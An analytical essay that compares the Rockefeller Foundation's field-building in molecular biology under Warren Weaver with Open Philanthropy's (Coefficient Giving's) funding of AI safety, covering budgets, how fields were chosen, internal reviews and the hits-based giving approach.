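# The Rockefeller Foundation's molecular biology programme as a precedent for AI safety

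## The two funding programmes in outline

Molecular biology is the study of life through the structure and behaviour of its large molecules, such as proteins and DNA. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, provided much of the field's funding from 1932 onwards and gave it its name in 1938. AI safety is research meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and testing models for dangerous abilities. Much of its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

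Both funders engaged in field-building, which means spending to enlarge a research field through people, posts, meetings and institutions, and not only to buy particular results. Both also relied on outsider recruitment, paying people trained in one discipline to work on the problems of another. The biology programme is over, so it may give some idea of what to expect from the AI safety programme, which is still under way.

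### The Rockefeller Foundation before 1932

The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller set up the Foundation in 1913 to promote "the well-being of mankind throughout the world". The historian Robert Kohler argues in *The Management of Science* (1976) that large private foundations were the most important patrons of academic science in the United States before the Second World War. Government and industry spent more, but on research they designed and carried out themselves.

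In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly funded buildings and endowments, and made almost no project grants. A university invests an endowment and spends the income as it likes, whereas a project grant pays for a named piece of research. One of the charities, the General Education Board, put $12.2 million into American natural science. By Kohler's figures, 98 per cent of that went to nine institutions and 1.1 per cent to research as such. The medical schools got $28.1 million between 1914 and 1932, of which $60,000 had gone to research by 1929.

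This lopsidedness arose because the foundation was rich and answered to no electorate, so it could be accused of dictating to scientists. That made its trustees, conservative men from business and public life, nervous. Giving a university a lump sum let the university decide how to spend it. The officers spoke of making the peaks higher, by which they meant strengthening the best institutions and letting competition improve or eliminate the rest.

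The policy's success made it less effective. American universities grew so fast in the 1920s, partly on Rockefeller money, that a foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer hope to influence the whole of academic science through large grants. To keep its influence, it had to narrow its focus. It also had to reorganise, because five separate Rockefeller boards had responsibilities that overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged them into one Foundation with five divisions: natural sciences, medical sciences, social sciences, humanities and medical education. It would devote itself to what Fosdick called the advancement of knowledge, which in practice meant university research.

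After that change, the Foundation rather than the recipients had to choose which problems and methods its money would support (agenda-setting, for short). The choice fell to a programme officer, an employee who finds, selects and oversees grants. The natural sciences division took some time to learn how to do this. From 1929 to 1932 it spent $11.9 million, two thirds of it still on capital, and went through several directors and acting directors. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, an entry in a reference work on American giving, conflates the founding of the division in 1928 with the arrival of its best-known head, who came four years later.

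### Weaver and his budget

In the autumn of 1931 Max Mason, who had become president of the Rockefeller Foundation the year before, invited Warren Weaver to New York to talk about running its work in the natural sciences. Weaver was a 37-year-old mathematical physicist who chaired the mathematics department at the University of Wisconsin. *Warren Weaver*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences (Rees 1987), traces his appointment to Mason, who had taught him and written a textbook on electromagnetism with him. Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress would soon come in biology, and that the Foundation should help biologists take up the methods and machines of the physical sciences. He also said he was the wrong man for the job because he had no training in biology, but they elected him director in January 1932.

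Weaver had been reading biology on his own at Wisconsin, but he never ran a biology experiment. By his own account, he also lacked the creative spark that makes a good researcher and had gone about as far as he was likely to go as a mathematics professor. Kohler adds that Weaver was conservative even in physics and thought the new quantum mechanics was a passing fad. He was an odd choice to lead a biology programme, which is part of why people still study the case.

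The division had roughly $2 million a year when he arrived. Looking back in 1970, Weaver put the total for the experimental biology programme between 1932 and his retirement in 1959 at about $90 million. Turning these sums into present money takes a price index and, for the larger one, some guessing. The US consumer price index (set so that 1982–84 equals 100) averaged about 13.7 in 1932, 29.1 in 1959 and roughly 320 in 2025. So:

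- $2 million in 1932 comes to 2 × (320 ÷ 13.7), or about $47 million a year.
- $90 million comes to about $1 billion if all of it went out at 1959 prices, and about $1.5 billion if Weaver spent it in equal yearly amounts.

The true figure is probably between the last two. The division began with $2 million for all its sciences, so an average of more than $3 million a year means that spending was higher in the later years, when a dollar had lost much of its 1932 value.

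The figure of $47 million a year is adjusted for consumer prices, such as groceries and rent, so it understates by far how large Weaver's budget was relative to other research funding at the time. Rees notes that in 1932 the $2 million was a large percentage of all the money available to support research in the United States.

Writers disagree about the programme's dates. The Rockefeller Archive Center has it running from 1933 to 1951. Weaver dated its start to 1932, the year he took office and put his proposal to the trustees. *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, an essay on the Foundation's methods, uses 1933, the year of the detailed programme and the first grants under it. There is more disagreement about when the programme ended. Around 1950 the Foundation began to shift its science money towards agriculture, following Weaver's exit plan, because government and industry were by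 then funding molecular biology on a larger scale than a foundation could. But grants for experimental biology continued, and Weaver's count of them runs to the day he retired.

This matters when comparing results with cost. The $90 million includes spending from most of a decade after the Archive Center's closing date, and it covers "experimental biology", which was broader than what a scientist would now call molecular biology. The term "molecular biology" was itself loose at first. The Foundation's annual report for 1938 introduced it for research that used "delicate modern techniques" to reveal ever smaller details of living processes, so the Foundation used it to mean biology done with the tools of physics and chemistry. By then the programme had already had several other names and had undergone a sceptical review in 1934.

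### Open Philanthropy and its budget

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for unusually cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) announced the new name on 18 November 2025. The organisation changed its name because it had mostly advised one pair of donors and now wanted to advise many. In a press release the same day, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

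Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation started funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when very few philanthropists took the risks of rapid AI progress seriously. A reasonable guess is that a few dozen people worked on it full time, but nobody kept a register of the field. Berger recalls that the early grants felt highly speculative, and that a lack of talent held the work back as much as a lack of clarity about what to do. The money went mainly to training programmes and young research centres, which had a lot of freedom to explore.

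The Rockefeller Foundation was already the leading patron of American science, and it narrowed its giving because the universities had grown too large for it to support broadly. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, entered a field that had hardly any funders.

Coefficient Giving has published two sets of AI safety figures for recent years, which differ in scope. The figures in Berger's March 2026 letter cover only technical AI safety research. Those in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a Coefficient Giving post from September 2026, also cover security and field-building.

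| Year | Technical AI safety only | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | not yet published | over $1 billion (September forecast) |

Few figures are available for the years before 2024. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects facts from elsewhere, repeats a third-party estimate of about $336 million for AI safety since 2017, or about 12 per cent of everything Open Philanthropy had given. The site labels this as a total up to 2024, but that is hard to reconcile with the table, where 2024 alone comes to half that amount. Either the estimate stops earlier or it counts fewer kinds of grant. It is useful only as an order-of-magnitude figure for the early years.

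The jump in 2026 surprised even the people responsible for it. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. By September it had also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. One of its reasons was that the progress and revenue growth of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, had persuaded its staff that very powerful systems might be only a few years off.

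Weaver's first annual budget, at today's prices, was about what Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety in 2024. If the forecast holds, the 2026 total will approach or exceed the lower estimate for everything Weaver gave to experimental biology in 27 years. The AI safety programme was the smaller of the two in money for most of its history, but no longer is. These rough comparisons are simple arithmetic on the two records; none of the organisations has made them.

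The two funders also differ in who controls the money. Weaver drew on the income of a fixed endowment and had to persuade a board of trustees, whereas Coefficient Giving depends on living donors who can decide to spend faster. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the recent acceleration across all its causes mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend sooner. That post concerns global health, which is to receive $1 billion through GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. AI safety has always been one of several causes at Coefficient Giving, much as the natural sciences were one of five divisions at Rockefeller.

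### Who has connected the two cases

Hardly anyone has compared the programmes directly. Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research funding, comes closest in FreakTakes' *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), where he recommends Weaver to the OpenAI Foundation as a model. Open Philanthropy's own staff looked for precedents a decade earlier, and their work is the most useful background available, though it omits molecular biology.

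*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examines how young fields grow and what philanthropists can do to help. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and now recommends AI grants there, chose his cases partly for their resemblance to research on the risks of advanced AI, as his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and partly for the quality of the available histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and looked more quickly at cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the American conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

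The Rockefeller Foundation appears in the study as an early funder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, but Weaver's programme does not appear, and it is not clear why. Muehlhauser skimmed the case studies in the *Almanac of American Philanthropy*, which has an entry on the programme, and he mentions looking briefly at other cases that he did not write up. He may have read about the programme and left it out.

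He mainly found that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods for building an academic field (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres, calls for proposals), and that these methods often work. Bioethics is the cheapest success on his list. Funders spent roughly $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and they probably played a major part in moving medical ethics from doctors to a new profession. His reading suggested that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the money, but he thinks it is hard to know for sure.

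Two of the cases are relevant to recruiting outsiders. The first is law and economics, a branch of the conservative legal movement. Its chief organiser, Henry Manne, ran several-week economics seminars for law professors, and later for judges. He also raised money for fellowships that paid for economics students to attend law school, and 16 of the 33 fellows ended up in academic posts. This is the study's closest parallel to Weaver's work with physicists and biologists, since in both cases a funder paid to bring the methods of one discipline into another.

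By contrast, the advocates of molecular nanotechnology, who hoped to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom, courted the public before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of chemists in neighbouring fields. The chemists shut them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure whether this stunted the field or whether its central idea was too doubtful to attract support. But a funder in Weaver's position could offer neighbouring scientists money, an advantage the nanotechnologists lacked.

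Muehlhauser acknowledges that he worked quickly. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories and wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, the case he describes at greatest length after bioethics. He also repeats a warning from Steven Teles, the movement's historian, against copying a successful movement's organisations, or "mimicking rather than learning". The conservatives' best institutions addressed weaknesses specific to their side at the time, and Teles saw no reason to think they would work for anyone else.

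### What one case can show

Under Weaver, who came from outside biology, the Rockefeller Foundation paid scientists from other disciplines to move into the field, and a major science grew up in the areas it funded. This is good evidence that a private funder can do such a thing. The programme is also well documented. Kohler worked from the Foundation's internal memoranda, so a reader can follow who proposed what, what the trustees cut, and which kinds of grant survived a bad year. A funder today can check its own decisions against that record.

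The case is close to worthless as evidence of how often such efforts succeed, because people study it precisely because it succeeded. Suppose thirty foundations each try to start a field, each with a one-in-twenty chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. Historians would then write about the success, and their account would be much the same if the odds had been one in two. Muehlhauser's collection helps a little, since it includes two stunted fields. But he chose cases partly by the quality of the available histories, and people seldom write the history of a field that failed early. His claim that such efforts "often work" is not based on a count.

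Machine translation offers a second test of Weaver's ability to start fields. In 1949 he wrote a memorandum proposing that computers could translate languages. Rees reports that two early specialists credited it with starting the field, and Weaver thought the proposal one of the two or three original and important ideas he ever had. The Foundation paid for some of the American work and the government for much of it. In the mid-1960s an expert committee concluded that the field would be unproductive for the foreseeable future and advised the government to support linguistics instead. Anyone who judged Weaver's ability by machine translation in 1966 would have thought poorly of it, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the Foundation never backed translation as it had backed biology.

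## How Weaver narrowed the science budget to one field

When Weaver took over the natural sciences division in 1932, the Rockefeller Foundation had not decided which field of science to focus on. In the mid-1920s an officer named Edwin Embree had started a programme in "human biology", covering human genetics, race and brain research, but it did not outlast the 1928 reorganisation. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who ran the division for a year from September 1930, wanted to develop the basic science behind agriculture and above all forestry. If he had stayed, the money might have gone to research on enzymes, photosynthesis and trees. Kohler attributes the choice of field to "historical contingency". Mason happened to hire Weaver, who wanted to bring physics into biology.

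### The plan of 1932 and Mason's cuts

Weaver gave his reasons at length in an essay for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*. He sorted scientific problems by how many variables they have. Before 1900, physicists did very well with problems of two variables, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. Then they learned to handle billions of variables with statistics. Calculating the paths of fifteen balls on a billiard table is hopeless, but if the table is huge and carries millions of balls, a physicist can work out how many will hit a given stretch of rail each second. Living things fall between these extremes. A cell or an animal has dozens of important variables, all connected, so neither method works well. Weaver called this "organized complexity". He expected the physical sciences to keep advancing without special help, and thought extra money would make more difference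 in biology.

He first published this scheme in 1947, so it may be tidier than his thinking in 1932. The memorandum that the trustees considered early in 1933 had a simpler argument, which was that people had come to understand and control inanimate forces better than living ones. The Rockefeller boards had contributed to this imbalance. Of the money they had assigned to particular sciences before 1932, nearly four times as much had gone to the physical sciences as to biology.

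Even so, Weaver's first detailed plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered most of natural science. It had four major sections:

- the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes", meaning the workings of living things
- the same three sciences applied to the earth and its atmosphere
- genetics
- quantitative psychology.

Minor sections also covered the structure of matter, physical and colloidal chemistry, and probability and statistics. Colloids are fine suspensions, and many biologists then thought they explained the special properties of living matter.

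Mason struck out psychology and all the minor sections. He kept vital processes, with genetics merged into it, and a little earth science, which he made clear was marginal to the Foundation's interests. He also ruled that a project had to bear directly on the programme and would not qualify just for being interesting. The division made a few small grants in earth science before the trustees ended that funding in 1934.

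Weaver first asked for a broad programme, despite his reputation for committing everything to one field. The foundation's president narrowed the programme in a year when money was short, cutting the subjects Weaver knew best.

The Foundation's 1933 programme statement, whose main provisions Rees reproduces, made it a principle to put interest in particular fields first. The officers would then look for the best people within those fields. Previously the Foundation had chosen mainly by looking for leading scientists and institutions. Wickliffe Rose, who directed much of the Rockefeller money for science in the 1920s, gave it to eminent scientists and, according to Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*, deliberately avoided choosing their research projects. The 1933 statement did leave a small reserve for unforeseen opportunities, on the grounds that nobody was wise enough to specify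 everything in advance.

### The "science of man"

The Depression was a bad time for a programme in basic science. People had credited physics and chemistry with raising productivity during the boom of the 1920s, but now many blamed them for unemployment, and some called for a moratorium on research until society had caught up. The trustees wanted to see social benefits soon.

Mason's cuts had also left Weaver's programme overlapping almost everywhere with that of Alan Gregg, who ran the medical sciences division and was building up psychiatry and brain research. The two men got on well, and in December 1933 they presented the trustees with a single programme that ran from psychiatry through hormones, vitamins, sex, embryology and genetics to biophysics. They called much of it "psychobiology" and intended the whole to add up to a "science of man". Gregg would take the work closest to psychiatry,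 and Weaver the sciences that needed more basic development before doctors could use them.

This arrangement let Weaver pay for basic biochemistry as groundwork for medicine. Kohler calls it "administrative shelter" and doubts that a plan to support the physical sciences for their own sake would have been approved in 1933 or 1934. He is probably right, given what happened to earth science.

Weaver made a grand pitch in a progress report of February 1934. He asked whether science could produce a genetics good enough to "breed, in the future, superior men". He also asked whether it could bring sex under rational control, cure disorders of the glands, turn psychology into a tool for everyday use and "rationalize human behavior". The first hope was eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by selective breeding, which then had many respectable supporters.

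The best-known critical reading of the programme starts from statements like these. In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, the historian Lily Kay (1993) argues that leading scientists and the foundations behind them steered molecular biology towards a vision of science and society that they already held. Her opening chapter is about "social control" as the Foundation's agenda in the human sciences from 1913 to 1933. One Foundation statement she quotes assigned the social sciences "the rationalization of social control", and the medical and natural sciences the study of what underlies "personal control". The statement appears in *The Meaning of Life* (2017), an article in the political magazine CounterPunch.

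Not all scientists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) recognised themselves in Kay's book, much of which is set there. Caltech was one of the programme's main beneficiaries. In *Letters*, an exchange with Kay in a Caltech magazine, a reviewer who had read the book as alleging a conspiracy mocked the idea that the institute's biologists had all been thirsting for social control, and told her that scientists do not think that way. He may well have been right about his colleagues, but this does not refute Kay's argument, because a foundation can have social aims that the scientists it pays neither share nor notice.

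The grants themselves are better evidence against her. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects: sixteen in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in hormones and nutrition, and six in genetics. The genetics research he supported during the 1930s included work on the chemistry of eye colour in insects. The genetics grants in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) were for the genetics of immunity, an inherited disorder called cystinuria, and a building for standardised laboratory mice. None of this would have helped anyone breed superior men. The Foundation had come closer to that with Embree's programme, which gave the biologist Raymond Pearl a large grant, partly for work on racial hybrids. It dropped that programme before Weaver arrived.

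The behavioural aims also faded from Weaver's grants, though they did not disappear from the Foundation. In 1937 it moved hormones and sex biology to Gregg's division, where psychiatry was already the main field. A full test of Kay's thesis would have to examine that division's grants.

On this evidence, her thesis explains how the programme won approval better than it explains what the programme funded. In 1933 the trustees wanted science that would help people manage themselves and their society, and Weaver promised it, probably sincerely. After about 1935 he promised much less of it and spent more on chemistry.

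### The review of 1934

The trustees approved the joint programme in December 1933 without open dispute, but at the same meeting they appointed a committee to consider whether the whole Foundation needed new directions. They had reason to worry about money, because the Foundation's securities had earned 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 but only 4.21 per cent in 1933, and the cost of winding up the commitments of the 1920s was about to peak. One trustee, Ernest Hopkins, said he was "definitely agnostic" about investing in knowledge for a distant future that civilisation might never reach. He wanted much of the money to go into studying crime.

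Fosdick, then still a trustee, chaired the committee and wrote its report. He had already taken Weaver aside in March 1934 to warn him against overselling the programme and supporting "bizarre" projects. He set up a panel of scientists to get an outside opinion. Mason nominated academic biologists, but Fosdick gave the chair to Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research. The Institute was a separate body that let its department heads work on whatever they thought important. Kohler suspects that Fosdick chose Flexner because he knew Flexner was unsympathetic.

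The panel did not agree on an alternative. Henry Dakin, a chemist with his own private laboratory, wanted less planning and "more scientific opportunism". William Howell, a retired physiologist from Johns Hopkins University, also feared for the independence of science, but favoured setting some long-range goals and endowing a few strong institutions to lead the way.

Flexner was the most hostile. He thought such a plan would close off some lines of research and tempt scientists into others for the grants rather than out of interest in the questions. He found it "anomalous" for mathematicians and physicists such as Mason and Weaver to dominate research in biology and medicine. He also disagreed with Mason that the programme was an innovation, since physical and chemical methods were general tools. He told Fosdick that if he had been a trustee, he would have approved parts of the programme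 but rejected it as a whole. He suspected that the officers had picked some of the projects to fit the scheme.

He was right that the idea was old. Biologists had talked for years about basing their subject on physics and chemistry. The geneticist T. H. Morgan and his school expected the next great advance to be a chemical account of the gene, and physicists such as Niels Bohr were predicting a revolution in biology. But an idea's age is a weak objection to funding it. Weaver told the trustees that many of the techniques already existed and that biology lacked support and direction.

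The complaint about physicists is harder to settle. Kohler thinks Weaver's background helped him, because he had no loyalty to any branch of biology and so thought about problems that several branches could work on together. Weaver was less sure, and admitted in his 1958 essay for the Rockefeller Foundation that he was too keen on the kinds of biology that can be measured exactly. He knew that systematics, the classification of living things, was necessary, but he found it hard to get very excited about it, so a systematist looking for money in 1935 would have had good reason to agree with Flexner.

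Fosdick more or less conceded that grants could tempt scientists away from their own questions. In his report, he observed that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. He thought this was an unavoidable result of having money to give, and asked the officers to be careful and tactful. In May 1936, however, Weaver told the trustees that a considerable part of his grants had added to the quantity of research in the chosen fields without significantly changing its nature or quality. If so, many recipients had taken the money and carried on as before. The grants would then have distorted science less than Flexner feared, but also influenced it less than Weaver wanted, since he judged the programme by the research that would not have happened without it.

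Fosdick said he had got very little from the panel's reports. He thought the Foundation had settled the question of planned research in 1928, and that Flexner and his colleagues were reviving an old quarrel. He paid more attention to David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, who supported Weaver. Edsall had told the president of Harvard that physics and chemistry would transform biology and medicine within a generation. But Edsall saw no dependable evidence that a large effort would bring quick results, and he thought some of Mason's and Weaver's claims too optimistic. He expected "a slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that would probably be of profound importance after a few decades. He was happy to back promising projects, even expensive or risky ones, but he opposed rushing into a comprehensive plan in the hope that money alone would produce results.

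Edsall was sceptical mostly about hormones and sex biology. Chemists had isolated the sex hormones in the early 1930s, drug companies had rushed to sell them, and newspapers had reported miracle cures. By the middle of the decade a backlash had begun. Edsall's forecast held up well for the programme as a whole, since the structure of DNA, for instance, came 19 years later.

Fosdick followed Edsall. In his report of December 1934, he kept the programme but asked the officers to proceed cautiously and maintain "a detached and healthy kind of skepticism" about it. He also called for more attention to the practical use of knowledge. In his draft he stated that the Foundation would not promote research as an end in itself, but this statement was removed before the trustees passed the report.

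The economies that came with the review turned out to suit Weaver very well. The trustees:

- abolished the "fluid" research grants that universities could spend as they liked
- cut fellowships in fields outside the special programmes
- told the officers to wind up older commitments as fast as they decently could
- ended earth science
- barred large projects and bigger budgets for the time being.

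Most of these measures hurt something that competed with Weaver's programme for money, and several moved decisions from universities and outside committees to the Foundation's own officers. They left medium-sized grants for named projects, which Weaver could choose himself. Kohler concludes that the Depression made the programme coherent by cutting interests that would probably have been diversions, such as earth science and colloid chemistry. Weaver had asked for both in 1932, so the Depression deserves some of the credit he gets for concentrating on one field.

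### From vital processes to molecular biology

The programme changed its name several times in these years, roughly in line with what Weaver needed to tell the trustees. He began with "vital processes". (The Rockefeller Archive Center has "vital essences", but Weaver and the papers Kohler cites both have "processes".) "Psychobiology" was the label while Weaver worked closely with Gregg, from 1933 to about 1935. In the 1934 review, the trustees urged Weaver to replace "vital processes" with "experimental biology". Weaver later explained that the old name had confused people and that the new one was also misleading unless read very broadly.

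The term "experimental biology" remained in use. It appears in the catalogue entry for Weaver's diaries from 1935 and 1936, and it was still the heading in the president's review in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1937* (1937).

Mason retired in 1936, and Fosdick succeeded him as president. In 1937 Fosdick separated the two divisions by subject, partly because the trustees disliked the overlap, and gave hormones, sex biology and nutrition to Gregg. Weaver was rather relieved to lose them, since they had gone out of fashion. He had told Fosdick he hoped that if the programme narrowed on one side, it would widen on the other. In December 1937, a week after the trustees approved the split, he asked for organic and physical chemistry, and so began to get back some of the physical science he had lost in Mason's cuts five years earlier.

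The split was imperfect. In 1938 the natural sciences division still gave $75,000 for nutrition research at the University of Illinois, and it paid for work on the chemistry of sex hormones in London and Zurich.

The new name, molecular biology, first appeared in the annual report for 1938. In his review of the year, Fosdick described how physicists had gone from atoms to the particles inside them, and how biologists, with instruments borrowed from physics, were now going from cells to genes and molecules. He called molecular biology "a small but significant salient" in biological research. He also used it to argue against a moratorium on physics and chemistry, since biologists would not have had their tools without those sciences. In 1933, by contrast, Weaver had used the public's disillusionment with physics as an argument for biology.

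The division listed eight grants under the new heading. At New York University, Robert Chambers was dissecting single cells with glass needles under a microscope. At Leeds, William Astbury was passing X-rays through wool and muscle to work out how their protein molecules folded. Biochemists at Columbia were building heavy atoms into food substances to follow them through an animal's body. The boundaries of the subject were vague even within the report. The division listed a Cornell grant for research on proteins and hormones under molecular biology, while Fosdick's review of the year listed it under organic chemistry.

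### Weaver's tests for a field

Weaver still had to choose a field within experimental biology. According to Kohler, he looked for one that had already had some success and showed obvious promise. It should not need heavy investment from the Foundation before it produced results, or be so well funded that more money would add little. Weaver's reports and letters from 1936 to 1938 show him applying these criteria.

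| Field | Weaver's judgement | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Important and growing fast, but government agencies and drug companies already paid for it | Supported mainly the biochemistry of vitamins |
| Embryology | Small and healthy; chemical and X-ray methods would lead to advances, but not for some time | Let it stay small |
| Biophysics | An "orphan subject", with no departments and few secure jobs | Declined to build it up |
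| Genetics of mammals | A long-range opportunity that needed costly institutions, equipment and staff | Treated it as a long-term investment |
| Biochemistry, cell physiology, other genetics | Established, with good laboratories and recruits, and ready for the new physical methods | Concentrated his grants here |

These also tested what the trustees would tolerate. A biochemist who applied a new physical instrument to an old problem was almost certain to find something new, and often something striking. This gave Weaver results to report while the larger aim was still far off. In a second review in 1938, the outside experts enthusiastically approved his programme, though they were uneasy about the term "experimental biology", and the trustees were delighted.

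In 1936 Weaver warned that the weakness of American organic chemistry would limit the whole programme, because biologists needed chemists who could work out the structure of natural substances. He thought the United States had fewer than five leaders in the subject. This was one reason he pressed for organic chemistry after the split with Gregg, although doing so looked like a step away from biology.

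Weaver's judgement of biophysics is the most surprising, because the subject, physics applied to living things, was as close as any to the idea he had persuaded the trustees to accept. He wrote to Fosdick in October 1938 that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because a profession with so little recognition offered no reasonable chance of a permanent job. To change that, a funder would have had to endow professorships, build laboratories, and recruit and train people systematically, which the Foundation was unwilling to do in 1938. Weaver suggested biophysics, as a subject for patrons with faith and patience, to a new foundation that was looking for opportunities.

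Weaver mostly paid for new methods inside disciplines that already had departments, students and jobs. When he came to a field with none of these, he passed it over. This does not fit well with how admirers now describe his method, which Gilliam sums up in FreakTakes as "true specialization in an extremely young field". Gilliam is right that molecular biology was young, in the sense that hardly anyone thought of it as a subject.

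### How much of the budget went to the field

Gilliam also estimates that about 80 per cent of the division's budget went to molecular biology for roughly two decades before 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. The Foundation's annual reports allow a partial check, but the result depends on what counts as molecular biology.

The figure of 80 per cent is too low for the late 1930s if it means everything that Weaver called experimental biology. The division had $2,829,870 to give in 1938, and the Rockefeller Foundation described its programme that year as "almost entirely" experimental biology. Two blog summaries by The Twentieth Century, *1939 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013) and *1940 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013), describe the next two years in much the same words. But the category was broad. The largest item listed for 1940 is $1,150,000 for a giant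 cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles, at the University of California.

Molecular biology in the narrower sense received a far smaller share. The eight grants the division listed under "molecular biology" in 1938 add up to $310,900, or 11 per cent of the year's total. The University of Chicago alone received $1,680,000, or 59 per cent, mostly for an endowment to support its biological sciences in general, including zoology, botany and psychology. Five years into the new policy, the division's largest grant was of the kind the Foundation used to make in the 1920s.

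The share was probably well below 80 per cent at the start, too. By the end of 1933 the natural sciences division had made only five project grants under the new programme, worth $185,000, although it had roughly $2 million a year to spend. A temporary ban on grants lasting more than a year kept that figure low.

In his 1958 essay, Weaver published totals for the period from 1932 to the end of that year. They come to $88.3 million, which must be the source of his later figure of about $90 million. Only $48.9 million, or 55 per cent, was for experimental biology itself. Another 32 per cent went to agriculture, which the division took up in about 1942, and the rest went to virus research, general support for science and exceptional items. Without agriculture, experimental biology's share rises to 82 per cent. Gilliam's figure is therefore about right as a long-run average excluding agriculture.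 It may be too high for the later 1940s, when the agricultural work was growing, but the totals are not broken down by year.

Weaver also divided the $48.9 million by type of work:

| Type of work | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic support for biology as a whole | $23.4 million | 48% |
| Branches of biology, such as genetics and physiology | $11.1 million | 23% |
| Biology with chemistry (by subtraction) | $10.7 million | 22% |
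| Biology with physics | $3.3 million | 7% |
| Biology with mathematics | $0.5 million | 1% |

The last three rows, which name the physical sciences, total $14.4 million. This is a low estimate of what Weaver spent on his central idea, because he counted molecular biology as a branch of biology, and some of the basic support must also have paid for physical methods. The $48.9 million is a better upper limit than the usual figure of $90 million. Under the same inflation assumptions used for the larger sum, it is worth about $540 million to $830 million today.

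## How Open Philanthropy chose AI safety and its research topics

Max Mason hired Weaver to run a science division, so Weaver only had to choose a field within science. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had billions of dollars to give away and no cause in mind. Most people told them to follow their passions, but Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that this advice did not help them much. They eventually worked with Holden Karnofsky, who had left a hedge fund in 2007 to start GiveWell with a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld. Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy.

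### Comparing causes

Karnofsky's team spent about two years choosing causes. They looked for ones that were:

- important, meaning that a lot was at stake
- neglected, meaning that other people were doing much less than they usefully could
- tractable, meaning that more money or work was likely to help.

A cause can look neglected because other donors have considered it and sensibly decided that nothing could be done. Karnofsky knew this, and his remedy was to have staff who understood a subject well enough to tell an intractable cause from an overlooked one.

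Basic biology did poorly on neglectedness. In *Breakthrough Fundamental Science*, Karnofsky (2015) considered research that opens up many new lines of work without having an obvious medical use, such as the discovery of DNA's structure. Scientists kept telling him that such work was very hard to fund. He found this plausible but did not think the area was highly neglected, because it often wins Nobel Prizes and some very large funders already worried about it. Open Philanthropy later funded some biology, including protein design. Weaver's field would have done better on neglectedness in 1932, since his $2 million was a large share of all the research money in the country.

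The choice also depended on staff. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy chose its causes partly through research and partly according to whether he could find the right person to work on them. Kohler's point about Weaver, that the field depended on who happened to get the job, applies here in a milder form.

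### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published an essay by Karnofsky on what he called "hits-based giving". He compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 early deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the second grant this is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, the same as for the first.

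Karnofsky had no preference between the two, but he suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like the second, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough.

On this view, a funder should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea that has them probably already has funding. Nor should it go out of its way to avoid controversy. Karnofsky also wanted few people involved in each decision, because a compromise among many people is usually defensible but seldom outstanding. He preferred backing a strong leader with few conditions to paying someone unremarkable to carry out the funder's plan.

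Karnofsky's historical examples were the contraceptive pill, the conservative legal movement and the Green Revolution, which greatly raised crop yields in poor countries. The Green Revolution grew out of the agricultural work that Weaver's division took up in the 1940s, so Karnofsky did have a Weaver programme in mind as a precedent, but it was the agricultural programme rather than the molecular biology one.

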